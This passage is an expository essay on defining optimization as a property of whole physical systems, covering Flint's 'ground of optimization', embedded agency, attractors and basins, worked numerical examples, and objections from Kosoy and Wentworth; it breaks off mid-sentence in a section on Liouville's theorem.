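# Defining optimization as a property of physical systems, without separating agent from environment

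## Why one would define optimization without an agent

Optimization, in its broadest sense, means steering some part of the world towards states that rank high by some standard. Computer scientists use the word for finding the input that maximizes or minimizes a function. Engineers use it for improving a factory or a product until it suits its purpose. In artificial intelligence (AI) research, it covers anything that reliably pushes events towards some outcomes, such as a chess program playing to win or a crew building a house.

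Most theories of optimization in this last sense start by dividing the world into an agent, which has a goal and acts, and an environment, which the agent's actions change. Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* drops this division and applies the word "optimizing" to a whole physical system that tends to move from a broad set of arrangements to a small one, even when something disturbs it on the way. In 2022 John Wentworth proposed looking for influence that survives over a distance, so that the exact position of the boundary between agent and environment matters little. Both proposals respond to problems with the usual division, and both borrow vocabulary from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

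### The agent and its environment

The ordinary picture has its standard form in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. The field's main textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), sets it out in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step $t$, the agent receives a description of the environment's state, $S_t$, and picks an action, $A_t$. One step later, the environment returns a numerical reward, $R_{t+1}$, and a new state, $S_{t+1}$. The function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ describes the environment completely by giving the probability that state $s'$ and reward $r$ follow when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent amounts to a rule for picking actions, called a policy, and its goal is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run.

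One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It has only two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when the battery is low, go back to recharge. It earns one point for each can and loses three if its battery runs flat, because somebody then has to rescue it.

The agent in this example is smaller than the robot, because Sutton and Barto assign anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily to the environment. That includes the motors, the arm and the sensors. It also includes the computation of the reward, even when the circuit that performs it is inside the robot's body. They also let the boundary between agent and environment depend on the purpose of the analysis. A driver's actions could be defined as moving the wheel and pedals, applying torques to the tires, twitching muscles, or choosing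 where to go. They ask the reader, as an exercise, whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these definitions.

Where one draws the boundary between agent and environment can affect the analysis. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considered problems in which some processing step could count as part of either the agent or the environment. The two versions describe the same problem, but they can have different value functions (a value function gives the reward expected from each state onwards), and the same theoretical analysis can then yield different guarantees for them. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that if an agent is a function from past exchanges to actions, and an environment is a function from past exchanges to observations, then swapping the words "action" and "observation" turns every agent into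 an environment and every environment into an agent. Without a reward, these definitions don't determine which of the two is the optimizer, so someone has to specify it separately.

### The Cartesian boundary

Wherever one draws the line between agent and environment, separating them requires that only two things cross it. In *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, Yudkowsky (2016) described these as sensory information, which goes from the environment to the agent, and motor output, which goes from the agent to the environment. The name comes from Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. Yudkowsky's examples of a violation are a psychedelic mushroom, which alters the computations a person thinks with as well as what the person sees, and an anvil that an agent drops on its own head. Neither can happen in a Cartesian universe, because the environment can affect the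 agent only through its senses and so cannot damage it.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general learning agent, has this property in a pure form. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it "a Cartesian dualist" because nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. They repeat the usual comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is running his brain.

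Real agents are made of the same matter as the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems this causes. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she wants to change. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and search for the best input. Emmy has no such function, because her decision is part of the world she is reasoning about. She is also smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it, and she is made of parts that she or anything else can alter.

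Suppose a can-collecting robot stores its decision program on a memory chip that its gripper can reach. In the textbook model, leaving chance aside, the environment's next state depends on its present state and the action, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, and the policy chooses the action, $a_t = \pi(s_t)$. The state $s$ includes the cans, the battery and the arm but not the policy $\pi$, so no action in this model can change $\pi$. But the real robot could alter the program on the chip and so change how it chooses later actions. A calculation of the best action that treats $\pi$ as fixed will therefore mispredict the effects of exactly those actions that alter the program.

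Demski and Garrabrant also conclude that an agent that can rewrite itself needs some assurance that the rewritten version will still work for its present goal, because its future self is, to it, "just another part of the environment". They present this as an open problem. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes milder cases that don't involve a robot altering its own electronics, such as a simulated agent that has to keep finding some resource to continue seeing clearly.

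One response is to keep the agent but place it inside the environment. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models an agent as a region of the environment's state space, with an input part, an output part and an internal part whose finite size limits what the agent can compute. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) had already gone further by having the environment carry out all of the agent's computations. In the extreme case, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they are not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. The same concern applies to any definition that drops the boundary between agent and environment.

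### States, attractors and basins

Flint's route is to stop asking where the agent ends. The robot with the exposed chip shows why this is at least possible. Write $m_t$ for the contents of the chip at time $t$. The chip fixes the rule; the rule and the rest of the world, $s_t$, fix the action; and the action together with the present state fixes everything one step later, including what is then on the chip. So if $x_t$ stands for the pair $(s_t, m_t)$, a single equation covers the lot:

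$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$$

Mathematicians use the term "dynamical system" for a state together with a rule for how the state changes. This description does not include separate actions or observations.

A state is a complete description of the system at one moment. The system's configuration space is the set of all states it could be in, and a trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through from a given start. A door with a spring that pulls it shut, simplified to four states, can illustrate these terms.

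| State now | What it stands for | State one step later |
|---|---|---|
| A | wide open, spring whole | B |
| B | half open, spring whole | C |
| C | shut, spring whole | C |
| D | wide open, spring broken | D |

The configuration space is the set {A, B, C, D}. A trajectory that starts at A runs A, B, C, C, C and so on, or in symbols $F(F(A)) = C$ and $F(C) = C$. A trajectory that starts at B reaches C one step sooner, and one that starts at D stays at D.

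An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay close to. The four states here have no distances between them, so it is enough to find a set that trajectories enter and never leave, which is {C}. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system reaches it. From the table, the basin is {A, B, C}. {D} is also an attractor, since a door that starts at D stays there, but it is trivial because its basin contains only D.

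The basin also determines which disturbances the system can absorb. Someone who pushes the door from B back to A has changed the trajectory, and two steps later the door is shut all the same. Someone who cuts the spring has moved the system to D, and it will not come back. (Changes of this kind, made to the state from outside the system's normal course, go by the name of perturbations.)

Some rules don't produce this narrowing. If the last column of the table were changed so that A led to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to A, the system would cycle through all four states forever, wherever it started, and never settle into a smaller set.

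### Two questions about the same door

One could now ask two questions about the door. Is something in it, such as the spring, an optimizer? Is optimization happening in the system?

The table is enough to work on the second question because it contains all the facts that a definition like Flint's needs. Three starting states lead to one end state, and pushing the door from one of those three to another doesn't change where it ends up. Whether that should count as optimization depends on the definition.

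The table does not show whether the spring is the optimizer. Asking that question requires splitting each state into a condition of the spring and a position of the door, and the letters A to D alone do not split the states this way. The descriptions in the middle column do, but the states could also be divided differently. The spring pulls, the hinges turn the pull into a swing, and the frame stops the door in the right place. The door needs all three to shut properly. Singling out the spring as the optimizer may be sensible, but it is a further claim that needs its own argument.

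Dovetail's *Optimization*, a glossary page from a research group that studies the theory of agents, distinguishes three terms. "Optimization" is the general phenomenon, an "optimizing system" is a system whose trajectory moves up some ordering of its states, and an "optimizer" is a specific region to which one may be able to attribute that movement. Dovetail adds that researchers have not yet settled on these terms. Flint goes further and would rather "dissolve the concept of an optimizer" and ask about the whole system than ask which part does the optimizing.

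An observer who asks about the whole system must still decide where it ends, which variables describe it, and how finely. A description of the door that left out the state of the spring would have no row for D and would make the door look unstoppable. But the observer can make these decisions before considering goals or minds, and can make them for a tree or a thermostat as well as for a robot.

The advantage of defining optimization without an agent is clearest for the robot with the reachable chip. If the robot rewrites its own program, the system has taken one more step under $F$, and no boundary has failed. One can still ask whether the cans end up in the bin afterwards, and from how many starting points. This is harder with definitions that begin with an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier measure, for example, scores an outcome by how unlikely it is that anything at least as good would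 arise spontaneously, where "good" means good by some agent's preferences.

The losses are harder to judge. The door closes reliably, but hardly anyone would say it aims to be closed, so a definition that counts this as optimization may leave out what made optimization interesting. The definition may also lose choice. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats every division of the world into agent and environment as one frame among many, but within each frame it takes the agent's free choice among its acts as basic. Under $F$, each state has exactly one successor, so there is nothing to choose from. Demski and Garrabrant criticize the boundary between agent and environment, but they also see this difficulty. They observe that one can ask how a different agent would have done on the same problem only after carving the universe into an agent and a remainder with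 an agent-shaped hole in it, and that this carving is "most of the work".

This is important for AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people intend them to pursue. Alignment researchers usually ask whose goal a system serves, whether the system is trying to serve it, and what the system would do if someone tried to correct it. Those questions seem to require an agent. A description that starts from the whole system doesn't identify one at the outset, so the question for both Flint's proposal and Wentworth's is how much of an agent can be recovered from the system's behavior.

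## Flint's definition of an optimizing system

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimizing system in words. In symbols, let $X$ be the configuration space and $F$ the rule that gives the next state, as with the spring-loaded door. The definition then asks for a basin of attraction $W$ and a target set $T$, with $T \subset W \subset X$, that meet three conditions:

1. $T$ is smaller than $W$.
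2. From every starting state $x$ in $W$, the trajectory $x, F(x), F(F(x)), \dots$ approaches $T$ and stays there.
3. If a perturbation changes the state partway, the system still approaches the same $T$.

The door meets all three with $W$ = {A, B, C} and $T$ = {C}, for any push that leaves the spring whole.

Flint wants $X$ to describe the whole physical system. For a computer minimizing a function, the configurations are the arrangements of atoms in the computer. Defining $X$ as the set of the function's possible inputs would be simpler, but it would separate the optimizer from what it optimizes, which Flint is trying to avoid.

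Condition 1 excludes things that merely stay as they are. A rock on a beach holds together, but it doesn't draw loose matter into the shape of a rock. Flint rejects a bottle cap as an optimizing system for the same reason. He doesn't specify how to measure "smaller" or "approaches". Counting is enough for "smaller" when the states can be counted, but a continuous system needs some measure of volume, and "approaches" needs a measure of distance.

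He also words the definition in three ways, and they are not equivalent.

| Place in the essay | What kind of thing it is | Where it may start | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | a physically closed system that contains both what optimizes and what is optimized | a "broad" basin | a "small" set |
| Introduction | a physical process in some part of the universe | any point in a "broad" basin | "predictably" to a "small" set |
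| "Defining optimization" | any system | any point in a set "larger" than the target | one of the target configurations |

A system might have ten states, one of which leads into the other nine, and never leave those nine once it enters them. It meets the definition in "Defining optimization", because the basin of ten states is larger than the target set of nine, but not the one in the abstract and introduction, because nine states out of ten are not a small set. Flint seems to intend the stricter definition, since he requires the target set to be small relative to the basin when he tests particular cases.

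Read strictly, the abstract's definition excludes any system without a distinct part that does the optimizing, and Flint says a tree has no such part. The definition also requires the system to be closed, but nothing outside a closed system could perturb it. "Closed" presumably means that the system needs nothing from outside to reach its target.

### A house and a tree

Flint illustrates the whole-system view by imagining a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, beds, lighting, a power source, building materials and a blueprint, along with instructions and incentives to build. The people, bricks and blueprint are all part of one configuration. Left alone, the chamber moves towards configurations that contain a house matching the blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the crew replaces it the next day. But if someone scrambles the chamber's atoms thoroughly enough, no people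 remain to build the house.

Flint describes building a house as a process in which many arrangements of healthy people and usable materials lead to comparatively few arrangements that contain the right house. This description doesn't mention a goal, whereas people would normally say that the builders have a goal and the bricks do not.

No such chamber stays in its target set forever, because the power runs out, the house decays, and eventually only a uniform gas remains. Flint suggests either assuming a power source outside the system or counting only what happens up to a fixed time. With a time limit, whether the chamber counts as an optimizing system depends on the limit chosen. The crew would fail if it had only one hour, or if the house still had to be standing in ten thousand years.

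Flint applies the definition to a tree, which has no builders. The system is a cube of space 100 meters on each side, containing fertile soil, air and one tree. Almost every possible arrangement of the atoms in that cube is a haze of gas, and only a minute fraction contain a living tree. The target set consists of the arrangements in which the tree has reached its full size. There are many of these, because the branches can divide in many ways, but they are still very few compared with all the possible arrangements. The basin contains every arrangement with a viable tree, even if the tree is still a seed.

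A tree still grows to full size if someone moves some soil, strips leaves or cuts off a branch, though the full-grown tree may be different. Flint adds that a tree cut at the base sprouts a new trunk, which is true of a willow but not of most pines. For most pines, then, the stump lies outside the basin.

He then looks for a part of the cube that does the optimizing and finds none. Natural selection explains how such trees came to exist, but it isn't in the cube and doesn't drive this tree's growth. DNA is a better candidate, since it stays the same throughout the tree's life and small changes to it can be fatal. But each cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies makes little difference. DNA also does nothing without the machinery of the cell, and the cell depends on the roots and leaves for water and energy.

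### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint describes optimizing systems along three dimensions. One of these, robustness, is how many kinds of perturbation a system can undergo, and how large they can be, while it still moves toward its target set. If someone moves a self-driving car to another street, it still reaches its destination, but it may not if someone alters critical bits of code in its memory.

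For Flint, robustness also makes optimization a matter of degree. A ball rolling into a valley still reaches the bottom if someone shifts it or changes its speed, but not if someone blocks it with a barrier or reshapes it into a cube. If a capable robot in the valley has the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint therefore calls the valley with the robot more robust and says it shows a stronger degree of optimization.

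But he also notes that the robot adds new weaknesses. One flipped bit in the wrong memory cell can disable it, while hardly any change that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill. The system with the robot withstands some disturbances that the ball alone does not, but it may be easier to break with microscopic changes. Flint gives no rule for weighing resistance to barriers against vulnerability to flipped bits, so his measure clearly ranks two systems only when one withstands everything the other does and more.

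Duality is the degree to which a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Flint's example of high duality is a robot that moves a vase to a chosen spot. If someone shifts the vase, the robot will fetch it, but many small changes to the robot would stop it from working. His example of low duality is the tree.

A system is retargetable if a microscopic change could give it a different target set while leaving it equally robust. Altering a few of the robot's memory registers is enough to make it move the vase somewhere else. A change that small generally won't make a ball roll to a different place. Flint puts the tree in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean altering the genetic code in all its cells at once. But his answer depends on when one makes the change, because a seed has far fewer cells than a grown tree, and the fertilized egg it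 came from had only one.

Flint suggests that retargetability may point to something like an agent. If someone can find the small changes that match a system's target set to their own goals, they can use the system to steer the world from one basin to another.

### The square root of two

Flint's first example is a short program that computes $\sqrt{2}$, and it is simple enough to check by hand. The program uses gradient descent, which lowers the value of a function by repeatedly moving a guess a small step downhill. Here the function is $(x^2 - 2)^2$, which is zero at $\sqrt{2}$ and $-\sqrt{2}$ and positive everywhere else. Its slope at $x$ is $4x(x^2 - 2)$. The program multiplies the slope by a step size of 0.001 and subtracts the result, so each step replaces $x$ with

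$$x - 0.004\,x\,(x^2 - 2)$$

It stops when the slope is within $10^{-8}$ of zero.

To see what happens near the answer, write $x = \sqrt{2} + e$, where $e$ is a small error. Then $x^2 - 2$ is about $2\sqrt{2}\,e$, and multiplying by $x$ gives about $4e$. The new error is therefore

$$e - 0.004 \times 4e = 0.984\,e$$

Each step removes 1.6% of the error, so about 43 steps halve it. Starting from 1, the guess goes to 1.004, then to 1.008, and the program stops after roughly 1,300 steps.

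Suppose someone overwrites $x$ with 5 while the program is running. The next values are 4.54, 4.20 and 3.94, and roughly 1,300 steps later the program again stops close to $\sqrt{2}$. Flint points out that this is unusual because most programs crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrites a variable they are using.

He adds that the output will be identical, bit for bit, if the program has time to fully converge, but his stopping rule ends the run slightly before that. An undisturbed run from 1 stops about 0.0000000006 below $\sqrt{2}$, and a run that someone resets to 5 stops about as far above it. So the target set for the program as written is a very short interval around $\sqrt{2}$.

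Flint's description of the basin needs a larger correction. Flint says the basin consists of every floating-point number, meaning every number the computer can represent in its standard format for decimals, but some starting values do not lead to $\sqrt{2}$.

| Starting value | Next values | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.004, −1.008, … | $-\sqrt{2}$ |
| 0 | none, because the slope is zero | halts at once at 0 |
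| 1 | 1.004, 1.008, … | $\sqrt{2}$ |
| 5 | 4.54, 4.20, … | $\sqrt{2}$ |
| 20 | −11.84, −5.30, … | $-\sqrt{2}$ |
| 21 | −15.876, 0.003, … | $\sqrt{2}$ |
| 23 | −25.5, 40.5, −225, … | grows without limit |

Rewriting the step as $x\,(1.008 - 0.004x^2)$ explains the table. The factor in brackets turns negative when $x^2$ exceeds 252, so a guess beyond about 15.87 in either direction jumps to the other side of zero. When $x^2$ exceeds 502, the factor falls below −1, and each jump lands farther out than the last. The program therefore finds one of the roots only from guesses within $\sqrt{502}$, or about 22.4, of zero.

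Very few floating-point numbers satisfy Flint's description. The usual 64-bit format has about as many numbers between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4 or between 4 and 8, and this pattern continues in both directions. Almost half of all the numbers are so close to zero that the slope is already below the stopping threshold, and the program halts at once. Almost half lie beyond 22.4. Fewer than 2% lead to a root, and only half of those lead to the positive one.

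The program still fits the definition with a smaller basin. If the guess starts anywhere between 0.1 and 15, it stays in that range and converges to $\sqrt{2}$. The failures farther out illustrate Flint's claim that every basin has an outer rim. He says that an optimizing system "dies" when it passes its rim, and he describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth passing the rim of its basin.

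The rim can have a complicated shape. Starting values between 15.87 and 21.00 lead to $-\sqrt{2}$, and those between 21.00 and 22.12 lead to $\sqrt{2}$ again. The bands keep alternating as they approach 22.4, each about a fifth as wide as the one before. Systems with many variables can have much more complicated basins. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Yuanzhao Zhang and Steven Strogatz argue that when such a system has several attractors, its basins should look like octopuses with many tentacles. A small push in one direction could move the system out of a basin like that when a large push in another would not, so no single number for the size of a tolerable perturbation would describe the basin well.

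The program is also a clear example of retargetability. If the 2 in the slope is changed to a 3, the program converges to $\sqrt{3}$ instead, and its rim moves only from 22.41 to 22.43. The two numbers differ by one bit in binary (10 and 11).

### Optimizing systems and attractors

In the introduction to *The ground of optimization*, Flint says that an optimizing system is what dynamical systems theory calls a dynamical system with one or more attractors. Later he says only that the two ideas are very close, which is more accurate, because an attractor has to draw in nearby states but its basin need not be broad.

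Flint also lets a single target set contain many alternatives, such as the several low points of an uneven valley or all the possible full-grown trees, whereas mathematicians would usually count $\sqrt{2}$ and $-\sqrt{2}$ as separate attractors of the program. Overwriting $x$ with 20 ruins the calculation if the target set contains only $\sqrt{2}$, but does no harm if it contains both roots. The equation doesn't determine which target set to use, so someone has to choose.

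Flint mistakenly gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, an attractor in which the system repeats a loop of states. As he notes, a satellite does not return to its old orbit after a push. A clock's pendulum is a better example, because the clock's mechanism restores the pendulum's usual swing after a small disturbance.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, reviewed the essay for LessWrong's *2020 Review*, in which the forum's readers reassessed posts from that year. She argues that Flint's definition is the standard notion of an attractor. Flint had written that he did not know whether the theory covered systems that converge along some dimensions but not others. Kosoy replies that it does, and that this is standard. For instance, a ball in a long, level gutter settles on the lowest line but can stop anywhere along it, so the attractor is the whole line. Flint never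 claims that the mathematics is new, so the main question is what he does with it. Kosoy has doubts about that too, chiefly because the definition leaves out learning.

### Does the perturbation clause add anything?

Kosoy also argues that condition 3 is redundant because condition 2 already covers every state in the basin. If a perturbation leaves the system in the basin, condition 2 guarantees that the system will approach the target from its new state. This is correct for any finite number of perturbations, because condition 2 applies to the state after the last one.

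Flint's definition is less clear when the perturbations never stop. If someone pushed the door from B back to A every time it reached B, the door would never leave its basin, but it would never shut either. Similarly, the program would recover from a single addition of 0.01 to $x$, but if someone adds 0.01 after every step, the guess settles where the program's correction cancels the addition. This requires $0.004\,x\,(x^2 - 2) = 0.01$, so $x$ is about 1.83.

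Whether these cases count against Kosoy depends on what "tendency" means. If it means where the system would go once the disturbances stopped, the system still has the tendency and condition 3 is still redundant. If it means that the system actually reaches its target, condition 3 adds the requirement that the system recover faster than the disturbances set it back. For small, steady additions to $x$, the lasting error is about 62 times the size of each addition, so adding 0.0001 per step leaves an error of about 0.006. Flint's account of robustness considers the kinds and sizes of perturbations but not their frequency, which could determine, for example, whether a building crew that loses a wall every night ever finishes the house.

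Another difficulty arises when a perturbation changes something the model holds fixed. The program keeps its step size in memory alongside $x$. Near $\sqrt{2}$, each step multiplies the error by $1 - 16s$, where $s$ is the step size. This multiplier is 0.984 when $s$ is 0.001. If someone changes $s$ to 0.2, it becomes −2.2, and the guess jumps around without settling at $\sqrt{2}$. A model whose only variable is $x$ has to represent this change as a new rule replacing $F$, not as a move to another state. The basin calculated for the old rule gives no information about the new one.

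Including the step size in the state solves this problem. The pair $(x, s) = (1, 0.2)$ is then a state outside the basin, and Kosoy's argument applies as before. Following Flint's advice to describe a computer by its atoms would put the step size, the code and the wiring into the state. Kosoy is right about isolated perturbations at that level of detail, but the clause does add a requirement in Flint's own square-root example, where $x$ is the only thing that varies.

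In the atomic description, however, nobody can calculate a basin as one can for $x$. Flint says that the computer's basin contains the configurations with a "viable computer" running the algorithm, and he also refers to viable trees and viable humans. "Viable" is hard to define here without mentioning the ability to compute, grow or build. Finding the edge of such a basin therefore requires knowledge of computers, trees or people that the definition does not include.

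## Which systems the definition counts

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint classifies several simple physical systems as optimizing systems or not, and readers have since raised more cases with him. His definition includes some systems that hardly seem to optimize anything and excludes at least one kind of program that plainly does. In several cases, whether a system counts depends on how someone describes it, and the physics of isolated systems makes this hard to avoid.

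### Balls, metal bars and black holes

Flint counts a ball rolling in a small valley as an optimizing system. The basin of attraction is every place in the valley where someone could put the ball, and the target set is the lowest point, or points if the valley is uneven. The ball meets all three conditions, although few people would say it is trying to reach a goal.

A metal bar with one hot end is similar. Heat flows along the bar until the temperature is the same throughout. The basin contains every pattern of temperatures that doesn't melt or vaporize the bar, and the target set contains only the even ones. The bar is also very hard to disable. If someone saws off a small piece, the rest still reaches an even temperature, but removing an equally small piece of a robot's computer could stop the robot. So the robot doesn't clearly rank above the bar on Flint's measure of robustness.

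One reader asked Flint whether putting a big black hole in the middle of a galaxy would make the galaxy a system that optimizes for a really big black hole. Flint said it would, and that a large planet near several small ones would also qualify if the small ones eventually fell into it. He compared these cases to the ball, since a black hole doesn't respond meaningfully to obstacles, and he conceded that his definition is not yet a good definition of agency.

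Flint may have conceded too much about the galaxy. A star far from a black hole orbits it as it would any other body of the same mass, and a push moves the star into a different orbit. Flint excludes satellites because they behave this way. The galaxy converges on a bigger black hole only to the extent that its matter loses energy and spirals inwards, as colliding clouds of gas do.

In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail takes the same position as Flint on simple attractors. The group observes that most attempts at a definition will count any trajectory that starts in a basin of attraction, even though people care about optimization because it is unusual or impressive. It chooses to "bite this bullet" and to treat agents as the more interesting class of optimizers. The ball then counts as an optimizer, and it becomes the job of a separate definition of agency to exclude it. (The philosopher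 Ernest Nagel, who faced similar examples in his account of purpose, added a condition meant to keep them out.)

### Billiard balls and satellites

Flint excludes a billiard table on which balls are bouncing. If someone moves one ball a few inches while the balls are in motion, they come to rest in a different arrangement than they otherwise would have. He concludes that the table has no target set that it moves towards despite perturbations, and that it isn't robust along any dimension.

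This argument does rule out a trivial kind of target. Dovetail notes that for any trajectory, someone could claim the system was optimizing for exactly the outcome it reached. On the billiard table, that outcome would be one exact arrangement of the balls, and a single nudge would show that the table has no tendency to reach it.

But Flint doesn't consider larger target sets, such as the set of all arrangements in which every ball is at rest. Friction brings the balls into this set from any starting state. After a nudge, they settle into a different arrangement that is still in the set, just as a tree that loses a branch grows into a different full-grown shape. Leaving spin aside, a table with 16 balls has 32 position coordinates and 32 velocity coordinates, and all 32 velocities go to zero whatever anyone does to the balls. The table is therefore robust along half its dimensions, and Flint's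 verdict holds only for the other half.

One can also treat friction as a perturbation. Without friction or energy loss in collisions, the balls would keep moving until they fell into the pockets, except for any caught in a repeating path. The target set would then be "all balls in pockets", and real friction would usually prevent the table from reaching it.

Whether the satellite counts also depends on the choice of target. Flint excludes it because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back, which assumes that the target is the original orbit. But thin air slows a satellite in low orbit until it falls. If the target is wreckage on the ground, the satellite gets there from a wide range of orbits and after most pushes. If the satellite has thrusters that correct its course, it returns to its chosen orbit.

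| Target set | What belongs to the system | What counts as a perturbation | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the present orbit | satellite and Earth | a push | no |
| wreckage on the ground | satellite, Earth and upper air | a push, or a burst from the thrusters | yes |
| a chosen orbit | satellite, Earth and working thrusters | a push, or drag from the air | yes |

Drag and thrusters swap roles between the last two rows, because whichever one brings the satellite to one target hinders it from reaching the other. Flint's definition doesn't determine which of the two belongs to the system.

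The satellite fits Flint's description of it as a limit cycle only in the last row, because the thrusters there return it to its loop after a push. Without thrusters, that description contradicts his own conclusion about the satellite.

### The bottle cap

In 2018, the alignment researcher Daniel Filan used a bottle cap to object to definitions of optimization based on improbable outcomes. A cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, and the arrangements with every molecule inside are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements. Such a definition might therefore count the cap as an optimizer, which seems absurd.

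Flint answers that the basin and the target set are the same here. Water that starts in the bottle stays there, but a molecule placed outside does not tend to go back in.

One could object that Flint chose the basin himself, and that a different choice can change whether the same system counts. A bottle in a sealed room might have a cap that lets molecules in but not out. If the description covers only molecules that start inside the bottle, the basin again equals the target set and the system doesn't count. If it also covers molecules that start elsewhere in the room, those molecules drift through the cap and get trapped, so a large basin leads to a small target set and the system counts.

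A simple remedy is to define the basin as every state that leads to the target set, which leaves nobody a choice of basin once the configuration space, the rule $F$ and the target set are fixed. The basin then includes the whole room with the one-way cap but only the inside of the bottle with an ordinary cap, so Flint's verdict on the ordinary cap stands.

Whether a system counts still depends on the choice of variables, however. If someone squeezes a flexible plastic bottle cap and lets go, it springs back to its usual shape. A description that tracks the cap's shape instead of the water's position has many starting states and one end state, so the cap is an optimizing system under that description.

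### A solver with no intermediate guesses

John Wentworth's main objection is that the definition seems to wrongly exclude a program that minimizes a convex (bowl-shaped) function by algebra. His imagined program finds a formula for the slope, then solves for the point where the slope is zero.

The slope of $f(x) = x^2 - 6x$ is $2x - 6$, which is zero at the function's minimum, so one division finds the minimum at $x = 6/2 = 3$. Gradient descent finds the same minimum by repeatedly improving a guess. With a step size of 0.1, it replaces each guess $x$ with $0.8x + 0.6$, so a run that starts at 0 moves to 0.6, 1.08 and 1.464 and converges to 3. Like the square-root program, it still converges to 3 if someone overwrites the guess partway through.

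The algebraic solver has no guess to correct. If someone changes the 6 to an 8 just before the division, the solver returns 4 and nothing fixes the error. Changing the 6 would also lead gradient descent to a wrong answer, but gradient descent both relies on and corrects at least one variable, $x$. By Flint's test, then, only gradient descent is an optimizing system, although both programs solve the same problem and the solver is faster.

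Wentworth attributes the problem to the role of time in Flint's definition, which requires an earlier state outside the target set and a later state inside it. But a statement such as "find the $x$ that makes $f(x)$ smallest" doesn't mention time, and neither does the ordinary idea that a system makes some quantity big. Wentworth thinks it would be very surprising if the definition had to involve time when the original problem doesn't.

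He also gives an example of improvement along something other than time. In a heap, a way of storing numbers in a branching tree, every number is at least as good as the ones directly below it, so the values improve or stay the same along any path from the tips to the root. The numbers at one level don't form a single state that is better or worse than the state at another level, though one could call each path a timeline.

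Flint called the case fascinating and asked why the need for time should count as an objection. He asked whether the problem was only that it seemed inelegant to be unable to tell from a single moment whether optimization was happening. He also pointed out that many solvers that look direct use iteration internally. The quadratic formula, for instance, requires a square root, which computers often find by repeated correction. Many matrix problems reduce to computing eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space), which also takes repeated correction.

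Wentworth replied that these iterations solve subproblems. A program may converge on a square root and then use it in a calculation that doesn't converge on anything, so the target set of the iterative part differs from the goal of the whole program. He suspects that much reasoning works this way, with iterative methods solving small parts of a problem and some direct method combining the results.

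We can fit the solver into the definition by taking the configuration space to be the set of possible contents of the memory cell for the answer. Before the program runs, that cell could contain any number, and afterwards it contains 3, so many states lead to one. If the program runs in a loop, it also recovers when someone overwrites the answer, because the next pass writes 3 again.

As Wentworth noted, this argument works for any deterministic program with an output. A program that writes 3 over and over without reading any function would have the same basin and target set. The solver seems to be an optimizer in a much stronger sense, and Wentworth wants a definition that accounts for the difference. Flint's definition cannot, because it considers only where the contents of the cell end up and how they respond to disturbances. The solver is an optimizer because, if given a different function,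 it would have written a different number that was right for that function.

Flint's definition requires a target set of states, so it also excludes systems that keep pushing in one direction without an endpoint. For example, someone who wants to travel as fast as possible would try to go faster at any speed, so there is no set of states where they would stop. Flint agreed that his definition cannot handle this case. A ranking of states would handle it, but he worried that one can invent a ranking that almost any system appears to move up.

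### Why a large basin cannot shrink into a small target

Whether the billiard table and the satellite qualified depended on the variables and the target that someone chose. Flint insists on grounding the analysis in the whole physical system, but describing every particle would not remove the need for these choices, because the convergence he defines cannot happen in a complete description of an isolated system.

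Physicists describe the state of a classical system by the position $q$ and the momentum $p$ of every particle (momentum is mass times velocity). The space of all such states is called phase space. If $H$ is the total energy, written as a function of the positions and momenta, then each pair changes according to

$$\dot q = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \dot p = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

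where the dot means the rate of change over time. Now take a whole region of starting states and let each state follow its own trajectory. The region moves and changes shape. For each pair, its volume grows or shrinks at the relative rate

$$\frac{\partial \dot q}{\partial q} + \frac{\partial \dot p}{\partial p} = \frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial q\,\partial p} - \frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial p\,\partial q} = 0$$

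so the volume never changes. This is Liouville's theorem. The region can stretch into long, thin threads, but it always takes up as much phase space as it did at the start.

Suppose a basin has a volume of 100 units and the target set has a volume of 1. At any later moment, the trajectories that started in the basin still fill 100 units, and at most 1 of those units can be inside the target set, so at least 99% of the trajectories are outside it. Flint's first two conditions require a larger set to go into a smaller one, and no isolated classical system can do that at the level of its particles.

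In the four-state table for the spring-loaded door, B and C both lead to C, so someone who finds the door shut cannot tell from the table which state came before. A real door that has just swung shut has slightly warmer hinges and has stirred the air, unlike one that was shut all along. The two histories merge in the table only because its four states omit the heat.

For a ball in a valley, friction plays this role. Near the bottom of a smooth valley, a ball of mass $m$ roughly follows the equations

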